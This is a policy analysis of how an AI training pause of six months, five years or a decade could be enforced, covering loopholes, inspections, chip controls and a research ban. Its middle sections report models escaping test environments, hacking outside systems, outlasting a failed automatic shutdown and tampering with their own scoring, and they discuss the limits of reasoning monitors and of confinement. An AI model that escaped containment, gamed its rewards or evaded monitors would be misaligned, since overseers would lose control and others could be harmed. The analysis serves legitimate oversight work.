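The biggest omission is that nobody knows which capability is dangerous enough to defeat a pause, or how much training it takes. One way to allow for this is to spread the guess over a wide range. Suppose the dangerous level lies somewhere between 10^27 and 10^31, with each tenfold step equally likely. With threefold progress and 100-day runs, the chance that a covert project could start a large enough run would be as follows:

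| | After six months | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hidden chips | 0% | 23% | 83% |
| 500,000 hidden chips | 12% | 66% | 100% |

The range is arbitrary, and a wider one would give different percentages. But the table suggests that a precise date such as 3.1 years is misleading, because the danger builds over several years. It also gives a reason to find hidden chips before even a short pause, since 500,000 of them pose some risk from the start.

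### The loopholes compared

The last table compares the loopholes by how much each would multiply what a project with 10,000 chips can do. A loophole is "negligible" if it less than doubles this, "growing" if it more than doubles it but by less than 29-fold, and "decisive" if it increases it at least 29-fold, which is enough to reach 10^27 without any other loophole. The loopholes reinforce one another, so two that are only growing may be decisive together.

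The row for better methods assumes threefold progress. At 1.5-fold, the five-year verdict would be "growing", and at tenfold, even the six-month verdict would be "growing". The row for hidden chips depends heavily on how many there are at the start, because about 160,000 could reach 10^27 within six months with today's methods. The verdicts on small sites and secret factories are judgements not based on any measured rate. The percentages for political support are the chances that the agreement fails, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate and a constant yearly risk.

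| Loophole | Six months | Five years | Ten years | Input that most affects the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods | Negligible (1.7×) | Decisive (243×) | Decisive (59,000×) | Whether research effort keeps growing |
| New chips reach the hidden stock | Negligible (1.6×) | Decisive (98×) | Decisive | Whether governments track or stop production |
| The same money buys better chips | Negligible (1.2×) | Growing (7.3×) | Decisive (54×) | Whether the project can obtain new chips |
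| Hidden chips train for longer | Negligible (1.7×) | Growing (9× to 12×) | Growing (11× to 18×) | Number of hidden chips at the start |
| Gaming cards get faster | Negligible (1.2×) | Growing (4.7×) | Growing (22×) | Memory and links between cards |
| Training spreads across small sites | Negligible | Growing | Growing | How much the chips must communicate |
| Secret chip factories | Negligible | Negligible | Growing | Whether governments track chipmaking machines |
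| Political support fails | Negligible (3%) | Growing (29%) | Decisive (50%) | Whether the yearly risk rises or falls over time |

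## Measures for a pause of about six months

Six months is too short for any of the loopholes to do much damage, unless a covert project starts with about 160,000 hidden chips or more. The rules for a short pause can therefore be simple. They have to stop the largest training runs at the few companies able to carry them out, and inspectors need a way to check this from the first day. The parties also have to agree beforehand on the conditions for resuming training.

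Limits on chip production can wait, because they would hardly change the number of chips in use by the end of the pause. New verification hardware would arrive too late, because chips with built-in monitoring would take years to develop. Even if every chip made from the first day of the pause had monitoring, more than 60% of the chips in use six months later would be older ones without it.

### The 2023 letter and its critics

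The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause immediately. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

No leading company stopped. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In May, Google said it was already training Gemini. By outside estimates, Gemini's largest version took more compute to train than GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

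By that autumn, even people who thought AI might destroy the world were reluctant to defend the proposal. In a debate among them that Astral Codex Ten describes in *Pause For Thought*, nobody would argue for a plain six-month pause, although many had signed the letter. Most people thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause would stop nothing. This seems to have been true of OpenAI, but Google would probably have had to interrupt its work on Gemini.

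Critics also objected that the world would be about where it started after six months. It might even be worse off, because of the compute overhang and because the companies that cared most about safety were the most likely to comply. The overhang is a fairly weak objection to a pause this short, since the jump at the end would equal only three or four months of normal growth.

The point about preparation is also weaker now, because OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training that was under way in August 2026. But a ban that covered only training would still let companies prepare their next models, and AI systems now do part of that work. Lifland and colleagues suggest a rule that could slow this work by letting companies use a model for AI research only if its training finished at least nine months earlier. Under that rule, researchers at the end of a six-month pause would still be using models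 finished at least three months before it began.

### What researchers could do with the time

Some of the 2023 debaters preferred what they called a surgical pause, timed for just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to experiment on. Such a pause is hard to time because nobody knows when that moment has come.

Amodei gives a similar reason for slowing down now rather than in 2023. He writes that studying the alignment of the 2023 models was like trying to learn about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He also worried in September 2026 that, within six to twelve months, a group of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

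Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some idea of how much a company can do in a few months. Much of the work concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. If a task has a flaw, the model may learn to cheat. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers from other work to a security overhaul that started in April and had met most of its goals by early summer.

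Anthropic's researchers also trained a model on 80 tasks that they knew allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own scoring. Anthropic's public models behaved far better in the same simulations. Researchers could hardly have learned this from the models of early 2023, which could not carry out such long series of actions on their own.

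Six months is probably enough time for useful repairs and some good experiments. It is less clear that researchers need a pause to do this work, since Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks in April but does not describe halting training itself. Six months is far too short to build the years-long safety record that Scher and colleagues would want before ending a pause.

### OpenAI's halts in August and September 2026

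In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives this as one reason for the slowdown OpenAI announced on 18 August. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities.

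Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while researchers tested the new safeguards on smaller ones.

During this time OpenAI isolated its riskier jobs more strictly and extended its automatic monitoring. If an alert suggests a serious breach and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the job. The new safeguards caused a delay and also need extra compute for as long as they run. The monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers.

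The repairs were not good enough. On 20 September a research model found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and used it to contact a chatbot on the public internet. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

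This time OpenAI responded more broadly, pausing all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and testers had attacked the system again. In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, in what Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) describes as offline environments. OpenAI planned a fresh run rather than continue training the model that had escaped.

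OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's new central system, which tracks research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system itself breaks down.

Anthropic had carried out a smaller pause in August, stopping its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Most of that training had restarted by the end of the month, but some of the riskiest tasks were still awaiting human review.

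These halts are good evidence that a company can stop some of its most important work at short notice and restart it within weeks. They are much weaker evidence about a six-month pause across the whole industry, because each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and neither had to go long without new models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), called the changes a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

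### Checks that can start on the first day

Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already require companies to pause with almost no further preparation. It could place inspectors at the sites that companies declare, starting with the largest. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators would suit a short pause, because the evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees and could examine training as it happened. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has promised to admit such a team, but governments would probably have to compel some other companies to do the same.

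Inspectors could start by checking electricity records. To complete a training run of Astra's size within six months, a company would need about 160,000 H100-equivalents running the whole time. That is about 63,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which would draw roughly 125 megawatts. This much power use would be obvious at a site that was supposed to be idle. But most sites would still be serving customers, and a busy data centre draws a lot of power whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one.

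Inspectors therefore also need job records, which list the programs that ran, the chips they used and how long they took. Reinforcement learning makes these records harder to interpret, because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which is inference. Inspectors could compare the total amount of inference with the amount customers paid for. If a company had used tens of thousands of chips for inference that no customer had ordered, it would have to explain why. OpenAI's Control Room already tracks the inference done for training, so inspectors there could probably start with its records. Other companies may have less complete records.

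A company could falsify its records, but it would have difficulty hiding a large training run from the engineers who worked on it. Those engineers need a way to report one to inspectors, with protection from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidentiality agreements. Many might come forward, since more than a thousand employees of the leading companies have publicly asked for the means to slow AI development.

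The rules should also set a deadline of a few days for reporting incidents. According to TechSpot, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website that holds Medicare statistics in June, and the authorities didn't hear about it until September. A similar delay would use up half of a six-month pause.

### Conditions for restarting

If training resumed automatically after six months, companies could go back to the same runs with the same faults. But a pause with no clear test for ending it could drag on. Nora Belrose, a critic in the 2023 debate, predicted that the decision to lift a pause would become a political fight with little connection to safety research. This is a strong reason to set the conditions for ending a pause before it begins.

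OpenAI's conditions in September are a reasonable minimum for any company whose models have escaped or caused harm. OpenAI had to confirm that it had fixed the fault, then let testers try to break the system again. Someone outside the company should confirm the result, but no official US body has a clear duty to do this. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes the federal review of new models as voluntary and notes that the government had not published the details.

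A pause could also require companies to justify each new run in writing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documents, though it concedes that these can't easily be as rigorous as the ones for aircraft or nuclear power. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (1 December 2026) summarises a newer proposal for all developers, which would first check how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet specified the threshold for this check or how to pass it.

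A model could pass a test based on monitoring without being safe, though such a test is tempting because companies already monitor their models. Some monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works, and Fortune (2026) notes that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's goals accurately. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

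Lifland and colleagues would ideally have independent assessors estimate the danger from each company and enforce a limit, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. That would add up to an 11% chance over a year, which many people would find unacceptable. The estimates would also be highly subjective, and Lifland and colleagues admit that this option needs more preparation than the others. For a first six-month pause, a staged restart like OpenAI's in August would be more realistic, with small runs first and larger ones only if the safeguards work.

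The agreement must also specify what happens if a company is not ready by the end of the sixth month. Keeping only that company paused would give the others a reason to finish their repairs, but it would also put the inspectors under heavy pressure to approve everyone.

### Whether one company or country can pause alone

A company that paused alone for six months would probably fall behind its nearest American rivals. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an interviewer in February 2026 that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Firstpost reported. Anthropic stopped some of its training that summer, but only for weeks and after its own incidents.

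Companies could agree to stop together, but competition law makes this risky. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favors combining joint action by companies with government measures. For a full stop, a government order would be simpler, because it would bind all the companies in the country at once without requiring any of them to make a deal with a competitor.

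The country as a whole would still have to consider foreign rivals. The best available measurements compare the best closed models on sale with open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that, on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind those closed models. In October, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

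Part of the difference may come from the dates and the choice of models, but the two also measure different things. General benchmarks cover many skills that a developer can copy through distillation. Hacking is harder to copy this way because companies such as Anthropic block many hacking requests in their public models. Hacking also tends to require many correct steps in a row, so a model that is slightly less reliable at each step can do much worse overall.

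Both figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now, so the follower may need longer than that to catch up once the leaders stop. If it had been getting 80% of its progress from copying, as in Gan's main example, it would take about six months to close a three-month lag and about thirteen to close a lag of six and a half months. With no copying, catching up would take only as long as the lag. Neither measurement includes unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

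One country can therefore probably pause alone for six months, but it could lose its whole lead in general ability by the end. On the same assumption about copying, its lead in cybersecurity would shrink to a little over two months. A government that wanted to keep more of its lead could pause for less time or stop foreign developers from copying its companies' models during the pause.

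## Measures for a pause of about five years

No country could safely pause alone for five years, because a rival six months behind would probably overtake it after about a year. A pause of this length therefore needs an agreement between rivals. Over five years, better methods, new chips and hidden chips could also weaken the pause. Inspectors would therefore have to check declared data centres continuously, and governments would have to update the rules as the technology changed.

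*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed proposal for such a pause. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Friedman, its individual authors give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

### The terms of Plan A

In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in about 2029, while the United States has a clear lead. Each country declares its computing sites during the initial halt in training. The two governments then take joint control of the supply of new chips. They also locate existing chips and move them into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work.

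Training then resumes under the shared ceiling on capability. According to Astral Codex Ten, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still train and sell their own models, and people everywhere could use them. Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth AI creates.

Companies would have to publish their algorithms, but not the weights of their best models. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes two main reasons for keeping weights closed: anyone who has them can remove a model's safeguards, and a covert project could use them to start from the frontier. The scenario's forecast is that, if companies kept racing, superintelligence would come only two months after AI that outperforms top experts, so a project that obtained such a model might already be close to superintelligence.

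The ceiling on AI capability stops rising in about 2035, at the level of top human experts. The plan relies mainly on confining these AIs, so researchers would not have to assume that they were trustworthy. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the confined AIs did, guards would search visitors for memory sticks, and network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, making the copy take 20 years means limiting the connection to about 1.6 kilobytes a second. That is roughly the rate at which a chatbot sends text to six people at once, so the limit would suit a research site but not one that serves the public.

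*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that the pause could continue indefinitely past 2040 if alignment were still unsolved.

### Why the use of the time may matter more than its length

Plan A lets AI advance for several years before the pause, in the expectation that more capable systems will make the pause more useful. One of its authors describes three ways to use the time well. Capable AIs could do much of the safety research. Researchers could study systems similar to the ones they will eventually have to control, since lessons from older designs may not apply. Companies could also use safer but less efficient methods, such as keeping an AI's reasoning in readable text even if a hidden form would need less compute.

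This reasoning underlies that author's rough estimates of the chance of a great future, which are 95% with a well-run Plan A, 50% with crude compute caps and 20% with no slowdown. Under the crude caps, officials can't tell safety research from capability research, so they restrict both. By these estimates, a crude slowdown adds 30 percentage points over no slowdown, and using the time well adds another 45.

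Both slowdowns last ten years, so the estimates can't show that five good years are better than ten poor ones. The 95% estimate also depends on the plan working as intended for the full ten years. If the plan had a 50% chance of collapsing, and a collapse reduced the chance of a great future to 20%, the overall chance would be about 58%.

The argument also depends on whether people can safely get useful work out of more capable AIs. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought continued progress at the major companies would almost certainly end in extinction or loss of human control, even with close public scrutiny. One of the plan's authors replied that a complete stop was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

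Plan A is also harder to inspect than a crude cap on computing, because inspectors need to know what the computing was used for as well as how much was used.

### What inspectors have to confirm

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four claims that inspectors must confirm:

- Each operator really did the work it declared.
- The declared work followed the rules.
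- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large undeclared cluster.

If all four claims are true, nobody has broken the rules on a large scale. A government that wanted to cheat would lie about whichever claim inspectors were worst at checking. If inspectors had a 90% chance of exposing a lie about any of three claims but only a 30% chance for the fourth, the government's risk of getting caught would be 30%.

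Inventories and searches deal with undeclared clusters. To check the other three claims, inspectors need detailed declarations from each operator, including model weights, training data, code and some intermediate results. These are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues propose secure systems that let inspectors run agreed tests on the data but learn little more than whether it passed.

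### Accounting for chip hours

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 72 million chip hours in a 30-day month. Suppose its operator declares 60 million for customers, 8 million for safety research and 2 million for repairs and idle time. That leaves 2 million unexplained. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, those hours would be enough for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit that Scher and colleagues would set for a whole training run.

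Small errors also add up over five years. If inspectors could account for 99% of the site's computing, the other 1% would equal 1,000 chips working continuously. By the end of the pause, those chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, around a sixteenth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra's training. Across a world stock of 50 million chips, 1% would be 500,000. Combining small amounts of computing from hundreds of sites would be much harder than using 500,000 chips in one place, but careful accounting at declared sites could still matter as much as the search for hidden ones.

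### Re-running samples of the declared work

An operator could make its chip hours add up by declaring work it never did. To prevent this, inspectors can repeat a random sample of the declared work. They would load a saved copy of the weights, repeat a short stretch of training with the declared data and compare the result with the next saved copy. For inference, they would give the declared model the same input and compare the answers.

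The operator has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the inspectors will choose. If a share *f* of the records is false and inspectors re-run *n* of them, their chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the records are false, inspectors who re-run 300 samples have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, they need about 3,000 samples for the same chance. The number of samples hardly depends on the size of the site, so even a very large data centre would need only modest checks. In Gan's model, inspectors have to find breaches faster as a pause goes on, and re-running more samples would help them do that with fairly little extra computing.

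The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a false record when they re-run it. This is hard because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. Inspectors must either tolerate small differences, which a cheat might exploit, or require software that gives identical results every time. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might invent training records that pass a partial re-run, so inspectors would need extra tests. If those tests caught only half of the false records, inspectors would need about twice as many samples.

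Inspectors need computers they trust for this work, while the operator needs to be sure those computers won't leak its secrets. The inspectors could supply and run a small cluster inside a room that the operator guards. The operator would control every cable and search everyone who leaves. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a similar system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. Its design evaluates the samples on computers with no outside connection and doesn't require any chip that both sides trust.

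### Measuring power and network traffic

Re-running declared work can't reveal work that an operator didn't declare. Inspectors could look for undeclared work with sensors outside the chips. Baker and colleagues describe three warning signs: declared jobs that took longer than necessary, chips that used more power than those jobs needed, and an unexpected pattern of power use. Recognising the first requires knowing how fast an efficient operator could have done the job, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate this yet.

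Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, partly from power use and network activity. The operators in that result weren't trying to fool the software. Ansari also found no published false-alarm rate for methods based on power alone, so it is hard to know how much to trust a suspicious reading.

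Network traffic may be a clearer sign of training. Each time chips share updates to a model with a trillion weights, they may send about a terabyte of data, while a customer's question and its answer take up a few kilobytes. If an agreement limited each rack of servers to 10 megabytes a second, sharing one set of updates would take about 28 hours. Such a limit would seriously slow ordinary training but leave most text-based inference unaffected. It would work less well against training methods that need little communication. Ansari describes INTELLECT-1, a project whose machines shared updates only once every 38 minutes.

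Taps that copy passing data are cheapest where a data centre connects to the outside world. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates their upfront cost there at less than 0.01% of the site's cost. But most training traffic stays inside the building, where there is far more data to copy, and Cankaya expects that taps there will need to be introduced gradually.

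### Controls built into the chip

A chip that ran only approved basic software could also keep its own records. The software could log every job and sign the log with a secret key. In principle, inspectors would then learn exactly which code and data the chip had used, instead of inferring this from power use and traffic.

Other designs would limit the chip directly. Ansari describes one in which thousands of small circuits each hold an allowance of computing, which falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the circuits disable the chip until it receives a new licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

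Today's chips are a poor basis for such controls. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, not for resisting a dishonest owner. Its protected mode for confidential work also didn't support several chips working together, but frontier training uses many thousands. Baker and colleagues add that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security of chips from leading companies. If a serious flaw were found in 4 million chips costing $30,000 each, replacing them would cost $120 billion.

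Ansari argues that controls don't have to be impossible to break, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Even a government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, and inspectors could open a random sample to check for changes. A flaw secretly added to the original design would be much more dangerous, because it would affect every chip.

No single method looks reliable enough to use alone. If taps, power sensors and staff reports each had a 50% chance of exposing a breach, and their failures were independent, together they would have an 88% chance. That chance would be lower if one well-planned deception could defeat several of them.

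### Which tools would be ready in time

| Likely availability | Tools | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Now | On-site inspections, cloud companies' usage records, power meters, interviews, protection for whistleblowers | Operators can falsify records, and staff may stay silent |
| One to two years, with enough funding | Chip registries, location checks, taps at the edge of a site, re-running of samples | Little testing against a government that is trying to cheat |
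| New chip generations | Secure compute meters, signed records from large clusters, built-in off-switches | Existing chips would lack them |

Location checks are probably the easiest of the new tools to introduce. A server in a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the time the chip takes to respond shows the farthest it could be from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

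Re-running samples of training is less certain to be ready. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Plan A's monitoring technology will take one to two years, but Ansari lists re-running training among the methods that still need basic research and have no working prototype. *Fides*, a progress report by the hardware company Amodo Design, describes an open-source test version of part of the system. Of the 17 engineering tasks that Plan A's approach requires, Amodo rated only four as active and most of the others as not started or behind schedule. Two years therefore seems possible only with a much larger effort than the present one. At least the first two years of a five-year pause would then depend on inspectors, meters and records.

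Built-in controls would take longer still. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for them to come into widespread use. If companies started now, the controls would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, which is too late for a five-year pause that began today but in time for one that began in 2035. If companies waited for a deal at the start of 2029, the controls would be common between mid-2034 and the start of 2037.

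Chip policy also affects how quickly controlled chips replace older ones. The next table assumes that development starts when the pause does and that every new chip has the controls as soon as the design is ready. It shows how much of the world's computing power would still lack the controls after five years if no chips wore out.

| Chip production | Design ready after 18 months | Design ready after four years |
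|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 4% | 40% |
| Capped in H100-equivalents | 42% | 84% |
| Stops | 100% | 100% |

The 4% would still be almost four times as much computing power as exists today. A halt in production would keep the number of chips down, but inspectors would have to rely on outside sensors for as long as the halt lasted.

Governments may also lose the ability to require these features. They have it today because so few companies make advanced chips, but in Ansari's scenarios that advantage fades between about 2032 and 2036. Those dates are speculative, but they are a good reason to start developing the features before there is a deal.

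### Changing the rules during the pause

Baker and colleagues designed their inspection system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Better methods could allow smaller projects to be dangerous. If methods improved threefold a year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,000 after two years and 41 after five. If the pause held research effort constant, so that methods improved only 6.5-fold over five years, the run would still need about 1,500 chips. The system could therefore fail in about two years at the faster rate but remain useful for five at the slower one.

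Plan A's ceiling limits what AIs can do, so governments wouldn't need to lower a FLOP threshold every year. They would still face new technical questions. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that continues to learn while people use it. Such an AI could be very valuable, but a safety test before release would no longer show what it might become. Chinese regulators want to allow the technology and American experts want to ban it. The two presidents argue, threaten each other and eventually agree on a ban.

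*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that this is not a procedure for settling disputes. International agreements usually provide one, as the World Trade Organization does for trade, so that the outcome doesn't depend only on who has more power. Governments might refuse to sign without one, because a failed negotiation under Plan A could end in the destruction of data centres their economies depend on.

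One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author also thought open research and informal bargaining would be a clear improvement on the present. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why governments would accept the risk. A six-month pause could end before a serious disagreement over new methods arose. A five-year agreement should probably have a joint technical panel, deadlines for its advice and a default rule, such as a temporary ban on the disputed method until both sides agree.

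### Who gains from the deal

Even perfect inspections wouldn't settle how the agreement affects the balance of power. Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by offering access to American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. Washington would be least likely to accept those same terms. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as an attempt to hold China back.

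China may also see less need for a deal than it does in the scenario. The critique of the AI Futures Project points out that China leads the United States in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and many other fields, so its leaders may not believe that a lag of several months in AI is dangerous enough to justify foreign inspectors. The author who replied accepted that this would weaken China's motive, but said it would give the United States more reason to want a deal, because the country falling behind usually benefits more from one.

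Both countries have to want the same deal at the same time, which is hard to achieve. Concern about losing control of AI could give them a shared motive, but they would still have to agree on how to divide the benefits. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have their own demands, since their companies supply essential parts or equipment. Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities and access to selected civilian data centres.

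Citizens might lose some privacy. According to the critique, the network taps in Plan A would give governments access to readable text from nearly all AI use. Companies could promise not to keep customers' data, but the plan would guarantee this for only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while allowing up to 100 billion without that protection. The AI Futures Project author replied that the plan could work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would probably be worse without a deal. Inspection rooms that release only a pass or a fail could also help, as long as governments didn't secretly copy the data before it reached the rooms.

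### Who judges the evidence

Inspection equipment would produce many false alarms over a five-year pause. Suppose inspectors checked 1,000 data centres every month and each check had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. They would get about one false alarm a month, or about 60 in five years. If a real breach occurred during the pause, officials might already have dismissed dozens of similar warnings.

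Radar can give fairly clear evidence of a missile launch, but evidence of dangerous AI research might be a disputed opinion from a panel of experts. The critique of Plan A questions whether threats of destruction could keep the peace based on such evidence. Friedman similarly argues that the two sides would still have to trust the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes.

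Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly serious responses to an unclear finding. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, demand closer monitoring, stop the cluster temporarily and finally impose limited penalties. If a cloud company or government failed to report a breach it should have noticed, inspectors could treat its silence as a sign of involvement. These steps would give officials alternatives to ignoring an alarm or ending the agreement, though somebody would still have to decide when to move to the next step.

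The safety of an openly declared AI would be even harder to judge. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives a harmful design that passes all the safeguards as the greatest concern. In that case, the chip counts and training records could be accurate, and the experts who approved the design could still be wrong about what it would do.

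## Measures for a pause of a decade or more

Over ten years, better methods could make a legal training run more powerful than any that companies have carried out so far. If methods improved threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would after ten years achieve as much as 6 × 10^28 FLOP does today, about 60 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. To keep capability where it was, governments would have to lower a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 at 40% of its rated speed could do that much computation in 12 hours.

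As methods improve, clusters too small for inspectors to monitor would also become dangerous. At the same 40% utilization, sixteen H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, or 1/5,000 of what a model like Astra needs. Better methods would close that gap in 3.7 years if they became ten times as efficient each year, 7.7 years at threefold and 21 years at 1.5-fold. A longer pause has to restrict research to slow this improvement.

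The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI in November 2025 combines research restrictions with control over training and chips. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would make the main decisions by consensus, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The table matches the main measures to the loopholes they address. Its dates are rough, and those given as ranges cover both fast and slow progress in methods.

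| Measure | Loophole | When it opens without the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits that officials can lower | Legal runs match Astra | After 3 to 17 years |
| Limit on further training of existing models | Developers improve models that are already large | First day |
| Chips moved into monitored sites | 10,000 hidden chips match Astra | After 1.5 to 8.3 years |
| Control of chip factories | New chips reach a covert project | After 1 to 2.5 years |
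| Ban on research into better chips | Covert clusters get cheaper and use less power | After about five years |
| Ban on research into better methods | Sixteen chips match Astra | After 4 to 21 years, or suddenly |
| Action against outsiders | A country that never joined catches up | After about two years |

### Training limits and control of chips

The draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them with public weights. Governments can't recall those models, but they could stop anyone from making large changes to them.

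Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The technical body could then test the finished models. If models of the same size kept getting better, officials would know that methods were still improving despite the ban. That would be a better basis for lowering a threshold than a guess made years earlier.

In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The United States or China could therefore block any lasting reduction. That veto would be a serious weakness in a long pause, because thresholds may need to fall many times and each reduction would cost somebody money.

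Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. That is two-thirds of a six-month pause but a small part of a ten-year one. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites below 100 to be quite difficult. Enforcing the rule for clusters just above 16 chips would therefore depend mostly on sales records and on owners obeying the law.

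If inspectors couldn't tell what a site's chips were doing, the chips would have to stay switched off. Over a decade, controls built into the chips could take over some of the inspectors' work. Scher and colleagues expect these controls to take two to five years to develop. They hope engineers could then add them to existing chips within another one to two years, if governments already knew where the chips were.

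Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track each one to a declared site. The council could also cap yearly output at enough to replace worn-out chips and allow modest growth, so that no country could build a large stockpile and then leave the agreement. The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines, because chips last only a few years but a country that left with its own factories could keep making them indefinitely. The whole council would have to approve even a sale of machines between two members.

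### What the research ban would cover

The ban would cover research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, faster or more efficient AI chips, and better ways of making those chips. Over ten years, the restrictions on chip research could matter almost as much as those on methods. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host banned work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

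Making research illegal would probably deter most people and nearly all investors. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by these factors:

| Yearly research effort | After ten years | After thirty years |
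|---|---|---|
| Stays at its present level | 12× | 34× |
| Falls to 10% | 2.1× | 4.3× |
| Falls to 1% | 1.1× | 1.3× |

At the highest published estimate of the return to research, the figures for 10% would be about 4× and 16×. All of these figures are far below the 5,000-fold improvement that would make sixteen chips dangerous, so a ban that worked this well would leave little need to keep lowering the thresholds.

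The calculation assumes steady progress and a law that applies to everyone. A government with a covert project could exempt its own researchers, and it might not need many of them. Scher and colleagues quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute to develop a frontier model.

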